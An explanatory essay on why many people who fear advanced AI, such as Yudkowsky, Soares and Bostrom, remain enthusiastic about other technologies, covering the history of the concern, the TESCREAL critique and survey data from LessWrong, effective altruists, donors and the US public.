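# Techno-optimism and AI safety: why many people who fear advanced AI favour other technologies

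## What is techno-optimism, and what does it mean to make an exception for AI?

Techno-optimism is the view that technology has done, and will continue to do, much more good than harm. Some people who think advanced AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe for humanity also hold this view, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that humanity will not survive if anyone uses anything like current methods to build an AI far more capable than humans. On the book's website, they say they are not anti-technology and call superintelligent AI "a very unusual case".

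Yudkowsky and Soares say they publicly champion nuclear energy, cryonics (preserving people at very low temperatures after death, in the hope that later medicine can revive them), human intelligence augmentation (making people cleverer) and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to learn quickly whether a vaccine or drug works. They would let customers decide whether to use even a mad invention, if it endangers only customers who understand and accept the dangers. They even defend industrial London, where coal smoke gave bystanders lung cancer, because they think industrialisation left the world better off. This is their own account of their views, but they admit that some of these positions are unpopular with the readers they expect, so the list is unlikely to be a bid for sympathy. They make an exception for AI because they think gambling with the whole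 species is different from gambling with one's own life.

### Strong and weak optimism

People used the word "techno-optimism" loosely for a long time. The philosopher John Danaher tried to give it a structure in *Techno-Optimism* (2022). On his account, an optimist thinks that the good prevails over the bad, or will do so, by some distance. Mere improvement isn't enough. If life is mostly bad and the only change ahead is an extra ice cream for everyone each week, the future will be better, but not good enough to justify optimism. A techno-optimist also thinks that technology plays a key role in making the good prevail. By "technology" Danaher means all that societies invent, together with the processes that produce it, so confidence in the mobile phone alone doesn't make someone a techno-optimist.

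Strong techno-optimism holds that the good will certainly prevail by a wide margin, and that technology is both necessary and sufficient for this. Weak techno-optimism holds only that it is possible the good will prevail by a slim margin, and that technology's contribution is important but not decisive. There are moderate versions in between, and people can also combine strong and weak elements, for example by being very sure that the good will prevail by a slim margin.

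To defend any version, Danaher thinks, one needs four premises. The psychologist Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018) shows how they fit together:

- **Facts.** Life expectancy, child mortality, poverty and much else have improved greatly over the past 250 to 300 years.
- **Values.** These are the right measures of whether things are going well.
- **Evaluation.** Judged by those measures, the good now outweighs the bad.
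- **Technology.** Inventions in farming, medicine and other fields did much of the work.

Transhumanists think people should be free to use technology to extend their lives and enhance their bodies and minds. Their case for optimism starts from predictions rather than the record so far. They may be quite gloomy about the present, in which everyone still ages and dies.

All four premises can be disputed. Critics deny that more income and consumer choice make life better, or argue that people get used to each gain and end up no happier. Danaher replies that this may be true of felt happiness but is hardly true of lifespan. Environmental critics say that growth will run into the planet's limits. Optimists point to products that now need less material, such as the aluminium drinks can, which weighed 85 grams in the 1950s and 12.75 grams by 2011. The critics reply that total material use often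 rises even as each item gets lighter. Another objection is that markets, elections, scientific review and regulation determine which ideas a society turns into technology, and none of them specifically selects the ideas that make the good prevail.

The objection Danaher takes most seriously is that nobody can predict future technology well, so confidence about it looks like faith. He regards this as in a sense unanswerable and gives up the strong forms of techno-optimism. He keeps a modest version, which holds that technology can possibly help the good to prevail, that the outcome depends partly on what people do together, and that believing this makes them more likely to act together.

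An exception for AI is consistent with this modest version, because if the result depends on how societies select among inventions, an optimist can want them to reject one. Yudkowsky and Soares have more trouble with another part of Danaher's test, since someone who expects extinction on the present course can't also think that the good will probably prevail. They seem optimistic about the world technology has made so far, but their view of the future fits, at best, the weakest form of optimism, in which a good outcome is possible only if people act to get it. Danaher also points out that the difficulty of prediction counts against pessimists as much as optimists, so people who worry about AI need to argue for their forecast, just as Pinker must for his.

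In *Thoughts on techno-optimism* (2023), the economics blogger Noah Smith distinguishes "positive" optimism, the belief that plenty of useful technology remains to be discovered, from "normative" optimism, the belief that new technology will make the world better. For example, he expects huge advances in autonomous drones over the next decade, but he thinks armies will be the main users and isn't at all sure that human welfare will gain. People concerned about AI tend to think about it in roughly the same way. They expect great technical progress, often more than AI enthusiasts do, and that is a large part of why AI frightens them.

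Smith also separates passive optimism, the view that things will go well whatever people do, from active optimism, the view that they will go well only if people choose the right policies. He considers himself mostly an active optimist. He thinks technology is usually good because it gives societies more options, and societies choose tolerably well on average and over the long run. He concludes that scientists who refuse to build nuclear weapons or AI are showing a lack of faith in society's ability to use them well. That seems a fair account of people who worry about misuse, but a poor one of Yudkowsky and Soares, who fear an AI that nobody can direct. Such a system would leave society with no choice to make.

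### Andreessen's manifesto and e/acc

The best-known statement of the strong view is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October 2023 by Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Netscape, an early web-browser company, and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* argues that growth comes only from more people, more natural resources and better technology. Because populations are levelling off or shrinking and resources are limited, Andreessen concludes that technology is the only lasting source. He thinks that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology caused. In his account, markets direct how technology develops. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of the value it produces, while the rest goes to everyone else.

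Andreessen wants to raise everyone to the energy consumption of the rich countries and then multiply that a thousandfold, and he thinks the world's population could quite easily reach 50 billion. He describes AI as a universal problem solver that could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He concludes that slowing AI down kills people, and he calls those deaths "a form of murder". He also lists enemies, which he says are ideas and not people. They include "existential risk", sustainability, tech ethics and the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that a new technology should wait until its makers have shown it to be safe. He blames that principle for holding back civilian nuclear power.

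Andreessen's position is close to the strong end of Danaher's scale, but the fit isn't perfect. He denies being a utopian, and he closes by citing the physicist David Deutsch's view that the future is open and people have a duty to fight for a better one, which is active optimism in Smith's sense. David Meyer (2023) rejects the denial in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Smith endorsed the manifesto but disagreed with several of its choices of enemy. He notes that governments paid for much of the Human Genome Project and the early internet, and that the transistor came out of Bell Labs, a monopoly's laboratory.

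These views came from influential people. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Andreessen had influence with Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, and was due to attend Schumer's next expert forum on AI a week later. Andreessen's firm was still promoting the essay on 1 January 2026, when it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a podcast episode about it.

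Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that formed online in 2022. Its supporters want people to develop technology, including AI, as fast as possible, and most of them consider the risk of extinction from AI negligible. 404 Media noted in *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* that Andreessen put the acronym in his Twitter handle and linked to two of the movement's anonymous leaders.

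Andreessen and Yudkowsky both want more nuclear power, and both credit industry and science with most of what is good about modern life. But Andreessen lists "existential risk" alongside "de-growth", the programme of deliberately shrinking economies. This grouping doesn't account for people who want nuclear power but fear superintelligence.

### What the exception covers

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed a tenth of the world's population would be horrific but not an existential catastrophe, because the survivors could rebuild. Superintelligence, which nobody has built yet, means AI that is far better than humans at nearly all mental work.

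The systems that worry people today as possible steps towards it are frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, such as the models behind ChatGPT. The same model can draft a letter, write software and explain a blood test. Narrow AI does one kind of task. The system that steers a driverless taxi, for example, can't write a letter. *Stop AI*, a primer for beginners, warns against picturing the danger as a chatbot. It describes AI as general-purpose software that people can train to do everything humans do, and robots as the general-purpose hardware to go with it.

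The exception for AI is the view that advanced AI needs more caution than most technologies. It applies to AI systems that are general and powerful, so someone can hold it and still be enthusiastic about driverless taxis or use a chatbot all day.

People can make an exception for AI without believing that it will probably turn out badly. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The technology bucket error* gives the example of a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of an abundant world. Someone with those odds can still think that technology is generally good, and even that AI will most likely be good too. But the commenter considers 10% far too high, given the stakes and the difficulty of changing course afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic, and call the odds of winning the gamble awful. They and the commenter can agree that AI needs special caution while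 disagreeing about how much it needs and about nearly everything else.

### Halting, steering and building

That disagreement shows up in the policies AI-concerned people want. One group would halt frontier AI, some indefinitely, some for a generation, and some until developers meet specific safety tests. Yudkowsky and Soares belong to this group, and in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, also on their book's website, they answer people who think a halt is impossible. They point out that governments forbid private companies to enrich uranium without oversight, however useful the cheap energy would be. The United States also strictly regulates new drugs, housing construction and childcare, and every state makes hairstylists pass an exam. These examples show that governments can slow technologies down, but they are weaker evidence that rival governments would agree to stop. Several states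 built nuclear weapons while keeping uranium away from private firms.

The campaign group PauseAI also wants a halt and rejects the label "anti-AI". It complained about the label when the news site Transformer covered it in *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, and described itself as a group for AI regulation and safety. Transformer then updated the article to clarify that not all the protest groups oppose every form of AI.

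Other people who worry about AI want to steer its development rather than stop it. They would speed up work that makes powerful systems easier to check and contain, such as tests for dangerous abilities, methods for examining how a model works internally, and narrow AI that helps to supervise general AI. They would reserve hard limits for the most hazardous work. One example of this approach is the programme that Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls d/acc.

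Others build frontier AI themselves and try to do it carefully. Many safety researchers at the leading companies take this approach. They argue that people learn to control such systems by working on them, and often that somebody will build them anyway. Their fears are much the same as the protesters'. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* traces Sam Altman's decision to found OpenAI to the same body of writing about AI catastrophe that motivates the campaigners. Shared fears are little comfort to people who want a halt, because the careful builders are still building the dangerous technology. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's US branch, has spoken at a protest called Stop the AI Race.

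These camps overlap. A researcher may work at a frontier company, want protective tools to come first, and favour a halt if the tests go badly. Not all outsiders see these people as optimists. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Community Exists But Its Impact Is Uncertain* classes the whole community as "techno-skeptics", but distinguishes them from earlier sceptics, partly because some have money and careers that depend on the spread of AI models.

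## How did people who hoped for advanced technology come to fear AI?

Much of the modern worry about superintelligence started among people who wanted it. In the 1990s, on mailing lists and at conferences, they discussed life extension, molecular machines and artificial minds as things they might live to see. Yudkowsky was one of them. As a teenager he wanted someone to build a smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible, and in 2000 he co-founded an institute to do it. The institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, now wants governments to stop anyone from building such an AI.

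### The Extropians and the proactionary principle

The Extropians were transhumanists who gathered around the philosopher Max More and his Extropy Institute. They wanted to increase "extropy", which *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) defines as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. Intelligence comes first in that list, so an Extropian would probably have welcomed a plan to build a far more intelligent mind.

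More later turned this attitude into a rule for policy, which he meant as a rival to the precautionary principle. In *The Proactionary Principle*, he drew on a 2004 Extropy Institute summit whose keynote speakers included the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey. The rule starts from the claim that people's freedom to innovate is highly valuable to humanity, and it puts the burden on whoever proposes a restriction. According to the summary in *Proactionary principle*, that person should judge risks by the available science rather than popular perception, count the opportunities that would be lost, and keep the restriction proportionate to the probability and size of the harm.

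Whether this leaves room for an exception for AI depends on the version. An approving post at Econlib (2007) quotes a "triage" clause, under which people should deal with known and proven threats before "hypothetical risks". Superintelligence would always come last under that rule, since nobody can prove the danger of a machine that doesn't exist. In *The Proactionary Principle*, a later version, More still puts immediate threats before distant ones and more certain threats before less certain ones, but he also puts irreversible harms before passing ones. Because extinction is irreversible, someone could follow this version and still want to hold AI back, provided they were willing to count a harm that has never happened.

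### Racing to build AI before nanotechnology

Yudkowsky grew up with much the same loyalties. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, Jerry Pournelle's reply to the writers of the 1960s and 1970s who had predicted famine and exhausted resources. Yudkowsky recalled in *Raised in Technophilia* (2008) that he came to see history as a long fight between the scientists and engineers who had raised living standards and the sort of people who had once opposed smallpox vaccination and anaesthesia in childbirth. He distrusted even the mild remark that technology has risks as well as benefits, because he assumed that anyone who said it wanted either to win easy applause or to regulate the technology out of existence.

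In 1997 Yudkowsky set out to prove that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do. He reconstructed the argument from memory in a later essay, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. He reasoned that life might have a meaning, in which case some actions really are better than others. If life has no meaning, every action is worth zero, so that possibility can't affect which action has the highest expected value, and people may as well act as though life has meaning. Philosophers have argued for 2,500 years about what the meaning is, so he concluded that humans need a superintelligence to find out. If the superintelligence killed everyone, he thought, then either that was right, or nothing was right and nobody had grounds for objecting.

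The arithmetic at the start is fine, because a term that is the same for every action does not affect the comparison. The mistake is in the reasoning about the superintelligence, where Yudkowsky had assumed, without noticing, that any mind able to work out what is right would necessarily do it. Without that assumption, the machine could kill everyone even if doing so is wrong.

Yudkowsky's first doubts about technology concerned molecular nanotechnology, the hoped-for ability to build things molecule by molecule, rather than AI. In about 1997 or 1998 he debated whether defenders could keep up with attackers who had it. Other enthusiasts talked about unassailable walls of diamond-like material. Yudkowsky pointed out that diamond doesn't withstand a nuclear weapon, and that attack had beaten defence since 1945. By the end of the debate he had noticed for the first time that intelligent life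 on Earth might not survive its own inventions. He concluded that humanity had to develop AI as fast as possible, so as to have it before nanotechnology. He admits he had been planning to do this anyway.

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) described how to bring about the "Singularity", which Yudkowsky defined as the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. He proposed building a "seed AI", a program that would begin less intelligent than a human but could redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence gained each time for the next redesign. Volunteers would write the core as open-source software, and an industry would grow around it by selling tools that helped programmers. He guessed that the work had to be finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005, to be done before nanotechnology arrived.

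Yudkowsky also expected attempts to regulate AI, and wanted supporters to be ready to fight them, or to evade the rules if they passed. He thought some laws might force the project to move to Australia or even China. For several years, before he came to fear AI, his main reason for hurrying to build it was fear of extinction.

### Bill Joy's call to relinquish

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wanted to stop developing some of the same technologies. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired* magazine in April, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were threatening to make humans an endangered species. He dated his unease to a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. He concluded that the only realistic choice was "relinquishment", which he explained would mean "limiting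 our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge" (quoted in Singularity Weblog).

Joy's proposal caused an outcry, and people called him a Luddite. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply that appeared on the Extropians' website within weeks, accused him of ignoring earlier thinking on future technologies out of ignorance, and of slighting the people who had done it. One reply doesn't show what most transhumanists thought, but few of them seem likely to have accepted the proposal, because they hoped for longer lives and better bodies and expected genetic engineering and nanotechnology to supply them. Joy was asking them to give up much of what they wanted, far more than the later exception for AI would require.

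### What changed Yudkowsky's mind

Three months after Joy's essay, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now called MIRI, with Brian and Sabine Atkins. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI says its original goal was to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence entails greater morality.

Documents from the time complicate this a little. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's tax forms from 2000 to 2006 gave its purpose as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" meant having benevolent goals. In a 2001 announcement, published in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky says that his institute is starting to promote Friendly AI to other projects. Its long-term purpose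 was still to "directly implement" the Singularity. Yudkowsky was therefore working on how to make an AI benevolent within a year of the institute's founding, while he still meant to build one as fast as he could.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) explains how he came to fear the kind of AI he had hoped to build. He had accepted that making AI friendly would take work, but he didn't really believe that he could fail at it. He compares himself to a teenager who knows that car crashes happen and still doesn't wear a seat belt. His view changed in late 2002, after what he calls an insight into optimisation. An optimiser, roughly, is anything that steers the world towards some outcomes rather than others. It can be extremely good at this without aiming at anything humans care about, and humans would want only a small fraction of the possible outcomes. Yudkowsky reconsidered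 his AI designs from 1997 and concluded that, if they had worked, they would have killed everyone, including him.

He had thought that following the rules of science, meaning well and running the best project available gave him some protection. He now thought that "Nature was allowed to kill me" even if he did all three. He told himself that he wasn't ready to write code, which he says was a damaging thing to admit in a field that gave credit to people who claimed to be ready.

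Yudkowsky wrote this about six years after the event. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he says that he can't stand reading his old writing, that people who were there have already corrected him once, and that he isn't sure what order things happened in. MIRI's own history puts the realisation between 2000 and 2003. Still, the 1999 plan and the 2001 announcement don't depend on his memory, and they fit the outline of his story.

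Other AI researchers weren't persuaded that anyone should wait. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, commented under the 2008 essay that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving it first was unlikely to win. Yudkowsky, who had made the same argument a few years earlier, replied that people in a hurry wanted to go ahead without understanding even the basic problems he had already worked out, and that those problems looked to him like "automatic killers".

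Yudkowsky didn't turn against technology when he changed his mind. In 2008 he still thought he had been mostly right as a child about who opposed progress and what mistake they made, and he still complained about slow drug approval. He hadn't given up on building AI either. From 2013 to 2015, MIRI's official mission still allowed it to build a smarter-than-human intelligence itself, "as necessary". MIRI made an international halt its main policy goal only in 2023, after it had lost hope that technical work would succeed in time.

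Even then, MIRI said that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares still favour a transhumanist programme, but with the steps in a different order. They would first make people cleverer, for example by running human minds on computers, and then leave the problem of making AI safe to them. A commenter on the 2008 essay had found a message from December 2002 in which Yudkowsky already wished for research on enhancing human intelligence, but thought nobody would pay for it.

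Some readers think his career reflects less well on him. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives evidence that he has made dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions at each stage of it. The critic grants that Yudkowsky has probably thought about the topic more than anyone else and came up with many of the early arguments, and later said that the post's overall claim about how far to defer to him should have been either better defended or dropped. The worry about his confidence seems reasonable to me, since 2010 passed without the nanoweapons he had been racing against. But it doesn't bear on the flaw in his 1997 argument, which anyone can check without trusting him.

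### Bostrom's route

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar view without a change of mind. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and he describes transhumanism as including the eradication of disease, much longer healthy lives, space colonisation and "the possibility of creating superintelligent machines". In a 2002 paper on existential risks, he listed badly programmed superintelligence among them and recommended differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones.

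Bostrom's hopes for the future also gave him reason to fear, since the more good he expected from it, the worse it would be to lose it. He developed this idea in his work on "astronomical waste". He and Yudkowsky were soon working together, and Yudkowsky wrote chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković.

### Why the worry began among enthusiasts

People who already distrusted technology mostly didn't sound the alarm about AI, and a selection effect may explain why. To fear superintelligence, someone has to believe both that people can build it and that it might go badly. Someone who doubts that technology can transform the world has no reason to ask whether superintelligence would go badly.

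The effect could be strong. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 of 1,000 transhumanists expect superintelligence in their lifetimes, but only 100 of 100,000 other people do. If a tenth of the believers in each group come to fear it, 50 transhumanists and 10 others will be worried, even though the transhumanists are no more prone to anxiety than anyone else.

The historical evidence for this is circumstantial. Yudkowsky posted his plan to the Extropians' mailing list and two similar ones. Timelines lists his institute as a sponsor of the World Transhumanist Association's conferences in 2004 and 2005, and records that the institute gave talks on AI and existential risk at a life-extension conference. The institute's annual Singularity Summit, which began in 2006, covered regenerative medicine and brain-computer interfaces as well as AI. This evidence shows where the early discussion took place,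 but not whether people came to worry about AI because they already believed in powerful technology or because friends on the same mailing lists persuaded one another.

The selection effect also explains only half of the combination. It selects people who expect technology to be powerful, which Noah Smith calls "positive" optimism, but they needn't expect it to be good, as Joy shows. Their enthusiasm for medicine and nuclear power needs another explanation, and the obvious candidate is the culture they shared before they worried about AI.

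Many later recruits came from outside transhumanism. MIRI credits much of the shift in opinion in 2023 to public statements by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as did hundreds of AI scientists and public figures. Chuck Schumer opened a US Senate forum that year by asking participants how likely they thought doomsday was. People who had used ChatGPT could believe that AI might become powerful without spending years on a transhumanist mailing list, so the selection effect has probably weakened.

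Not everyone needs a conversion like Yudkowsky's. Brian Jaress, commenting on *Raised in Technophilia*, said he had never thought of judging technology as a whole until he had heard about many particular cases. It then seemed clear to him that technology had greatly improved the average life, but that this didn't make every specific technology good.

### The TESCREAL critique

Some critics think this history discredits the worry. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of ideologies that they consider closely related:

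- **Transhumanism** and **Extropianism**.
- **Singularitarianism**, the belief that people should work towards the Singularity.
- **Cosmism**, a programme of spreading into space and merging with machines.
- **Rationalism**, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason.
- **Effective altruism**, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.
- **Longtermism**, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority.

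*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute DAIR, presents a 2024 paper by Gebru and Torres as an explanation of how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a very wide range of mental work, became a dominant goal in the field. They trace much of the motivation for building AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread among people trying to build AGI, and that these people end up with systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They also think that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps these people evade accountability.

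*AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026), a post on the blog West Coast Stat Views, makes a cruder version of the charge, describing the quarrel between AI's enthusiasts and its doomsayers as "essentially a sectarian disagreement". The blogger argues that both sides believe large language models are about to become godlike, and disagree only about whether the result will be a golden age or an extermination. The blogger traces this belief to science fiction, particularly stories in which a sufficiently complex machine wakes up with a human lust for control and survival.

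The critics are right about much of the history. Yudkowsky did set out to build the superintelligence he now wants to ban, and the writing that alarmed campaigners also helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. If ambitious people conclude from warnings about superintelligence that it is possible and that they had better build it first, the warnings have helped create the danger.

But a shared origin doesn't settle whether Yudkowsky is right that a very capable optimiser need not share human values. The science-fiction charge also fits his case badly, because his fear didn't come from imagining that AI would have human passions. He was optimistic while he imagined that it would have human morality, and he began to worry when he gave up that idea.

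The label also groups bitter opponents together. The Extropians published an attack on Joy's call for restraint, and Andreessen lists "existential risk" among his enemies. In a guide to the paper, Globaia cautions that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views the paper describes, and that its claim is about the ideologies driving the race to AGI. That claim is narrower than casual use of the acronym suggests, and it hardly covers someone who wants the race to stop.

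Gebru and Torres agree with some AI-concerned people about what to build more than the tone of the dispute suggests. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of their paper, highlights their objection to systems with "undefined" applications. Instead of trying to build a machine that knows everything, they urge work on defined tasks, for which researchers can develop safety protocols. Yudkowsky and Soares would also give up such a machine, though they fear extinction, while Gebru and Torres object to discrimination and concentrated power.

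## How common is it to be worried about AI and in favour of other technologies?

Yudkowsky, Soares and Bostrom fear superintelligence and like most other technologies, but three prominent people may well be unusual. No published survey seems to have asked AI safety researchers directly what they think of nuclear power, medicine or transport. The evidence for the claim that AI-concerned people are keener on technology than the average person therefore comes from surveys of the communities many of them belong to, their public statements, and what their donors fund.

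### The LessWrong censuses

LessWrong is a web forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays on how to reason. Volunteers have run a census of its readers in most years since 2009, and 279 people answered the 2024 census. The organiser opened another in December 2025, but *Surveys*, LessWrong's index of such polls, lists no results from it.

These readers are worried about the future. In 2024 the median respondent gave a 30% chance that a catastrophe would kill more than 90% of humanity by 2100. That estimate covers every possible cause, not just AI. But about 53% said they belonged, fully or "sorta", to the AI alignment community, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals humans intend.

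They also use AI a great deal. When asked about large language models such as ChatGPT, 59% said they used them at least daily, and only 3% had never used one directly. By comparison, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found in early 2025 that 34% of US adults had ever used ChatGPT. It would be odd for someone who disliked technology in general to use AI this often, although people do use things they disapprove of.

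The longest-running evidence is about cryonics. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* counted 47 people among 2,565 respondents who had signed up or were finishing the paperwork. About 2,500 people had done so worldwide, so signing up was roughly 50,000 times as common among respondents as in the world's population. That comparison is unfair because most people have no realistic way to buy cryonics, but if only one person in a hundred could buy it, the ratio would still be about 500. Effective altruists were more interested than other respondents.

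Later censuses repeated the question, "Are you signed up for cryonics?" The 2022 figures come from *2022 Survey Results*.

| Answer | 2022 (172 answers) | 2023 (526 answers) | 2024 (262 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed up, or finishing the paperwork | 2.9% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Would like to, but haven't or can't locally | 32.6% | 29.1% | 25.2% |
| Still considering it | 32.0% | 33.8% | 36.3% |
| Don't want to | 29.1% | 28.9% | 29.8% |
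| Never thought about it, or don't understand it | 3.5% | 3.6% | 3.8% |

The samples are too small to infer much from the year-to-year changes. But in all three years most respondents had signed up, wanted to, or were considering it, which would be remarkable in almost any other group.

Cryonics is a strange test of techno-optimism, though. In 2023 the people who had signed up gave it a median 17.5% chance of working, so most were paying for something they thought would probably fail. That shows a willingness to gamble with their own lives more than trust in technology. The enthusiasm isn't shared by the whole community, either. In 2016, 14% of those who answered a question about their frustrations with LessWrong named its interest in cryonics as a major one, and the Brain Preservation Foundation found less interest among people who worked in biology and neuroscience.

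In the 2023 census, 400 people rated the statement "Genetically modified organisms will make farming more effective in the future" on a five-point scale. The average was 4.6, and at least three-quarters agreed. They agreed less with the idea that people should eat local, seasonal food to save the environment, which averaged 2.3. The question about modified crops measures what Noah Smith calls "positive" optimism, since someone can expect the crops to work and still not want them.

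The same census gives some idea of how many worried respondents also liked the crops. Half the respondents put the chance of avoiding a catastrophe on the scale described above at 65% or less. Even if everyone who didn't agree about crops was in that more pessimistic half, about 50% of that half would still have agreed, and the real share was probably much higher. This estimate is rough because somewhat different people answered the two questions, and because the catastrophe question's title contradicted its wording, so some people may have answered it backwards. The organiser fixed the contradiction the next year.

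There is also weak evidence about attitudes to human enhancement. In 2024 the organiser asked, "How much would you pay in USD for an extra five points of IQ?" The median answer among 186 people was $20,000, and nobody gave a negative price. The exact sum means little, because the question was one of four designed to test whether people's valuations were consistent, and they were not very consistent.

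A bigger problem is that the people who fill in these censuses are not typical of the public. In 2024, 92% of respondents were male at birth, their median age was 31, and well over half worked or studied in computing. Young men who write software may well like technology more than the average person does, whether or not they worry about AI. The right comparison would be with other young programmers, but the censuses don't include them.

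### Alignment researchers and effective altruists

*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (Berg, 2024) reports on two surveys by the technology company AE Studio, one of alignment researchers and one of the wider effective altruism community. About 375 people responded in total. This sample is much closer to the people the claim is about. But the surveys mostly covered alignment research, effective altruism, and the respondents' personalities and moral views, so they can't establish what alignment researchers think of new reactors or faster drug trials.

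In a 2024 survey of effective altruists by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 70% placed themselves on the left, 4.5% on the right, and 7.3% called themselves libertarian. Libertarians were more common on LessWrong, at 27.5% in 2024, but liberals still outnumbered them. So people who fear AI and like other technologies tend to disagree with Andreessen about politics as well as about AI.

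About 46% of the effective altruists were vegetarian or vegan. People give up meat for many reasons, but a common one in this movement is opposition to factory farming, a modern technology that makes food cheaper. Many of these people seem willing to object to a technology when they think its victims have no say in it.

People in these circles vary a lot in how much caution they want for AI. In an online poll of 39 voters in August 2025 on whether to speed AI up or slow it down, 13% wanted nobody ever to build AGI, 26% wanted some kind of pause immediately, and 21% wanted a pause if a particular event or threshold came. Another 31% preferred other regulation, and 5% wanted to accelerate. The sample was small and self-selected, so it can't represent a wider group, but the spread fits the disagreement between people who would halt frontier AI and people who would steer it.

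### What donors pay for

Spending can be better evidence of people's views than the opinions they state. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is one of the largest funders of AI safety. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical AI safety research and said it expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months.

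A month later it launched the Abundance and Growth Fund, with at least $120 million to spend over three years. Most techno-optimists would agree with its stated reasons. It credited economic growth and scientific progress with much of the improvement in human health and living standards, and thought better policy could speed both up. The fund supports work such as loosening rules that delay housing and energy projects, and improving how governments fund science.

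The fund's $120 million comes to $40 million a year, which is substantial compared with the AI safety grants, although those were only part of the organisation's AI spending. At the least, the organisation's leaders didn't think their fear of AI was a reason not to try to speed up progress.

The people who work there don't necessarily hold both views. Different teams run the two programmes, and the organisation deliberately divides its money among causes that rest on different assumptions. Accepting one of its grants also doesn't mean that an AI safety researcher endorses its housing policy.

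Vitalik Buterin is a clearer case because he is one person. In 2021 he gave the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, cryptocurrency worth more than $600 million on paper. He has also funded research on slowing or reversing ageing. These donations fit d/acc well, but Buterin is another prominent enthusiast, so they are weak evidence about ordinary people who worry about AI.

### What the public thinks

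In June 2025 Pew asked 5,023 US adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, 10% were more excited than concerned, and 38% felt both equally. By that measure, far more people worry about AI than read LessWrong.

But most of them probably aren't worried about the same thing. Pew asked about daily life, where the obvious fears are about jobs, relationships and whether what people read is true. The title of a December 2025 post in LessWrong's index gives the share of the US public who are aware of existential risk from AI as 24%, though people can be aware of a risk without believing in it. Many people do favour strict limits when asked directly about superhuman AI. In an autumn 2025 poll of 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, 64% said that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody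 should develop it at all. The institute campaigns for that policy, so the result would be more convincing if pollsters with no stake in it got similar answers.

The public's worry about AI doesn't extend equally to other technologies. Pew found in spring 2025 that 59% of US adults favoured building more nuclear power plants, up from 43% in 2020, a period in which concern about AI also grew. But in a 2025 survey by the motoring organisation AAA, about six in ten US drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a driverless car. Many AI-concerned techno-optimists welcome driverless cars, so the public seems to be wary of more technologies than they are.

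People also distinguish between uses of AI. In the June 2025 poll, 66% said that AI should play at least a small role in developing new medicines, and 74% said the same of weather forecasting, but 73% thought it should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. If 50% of the public are mainly concerned about AI and 66% want it to help develop medicines, the two figures add up to 116%, so at least 16% must hold both opinions. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 33% would hold both.

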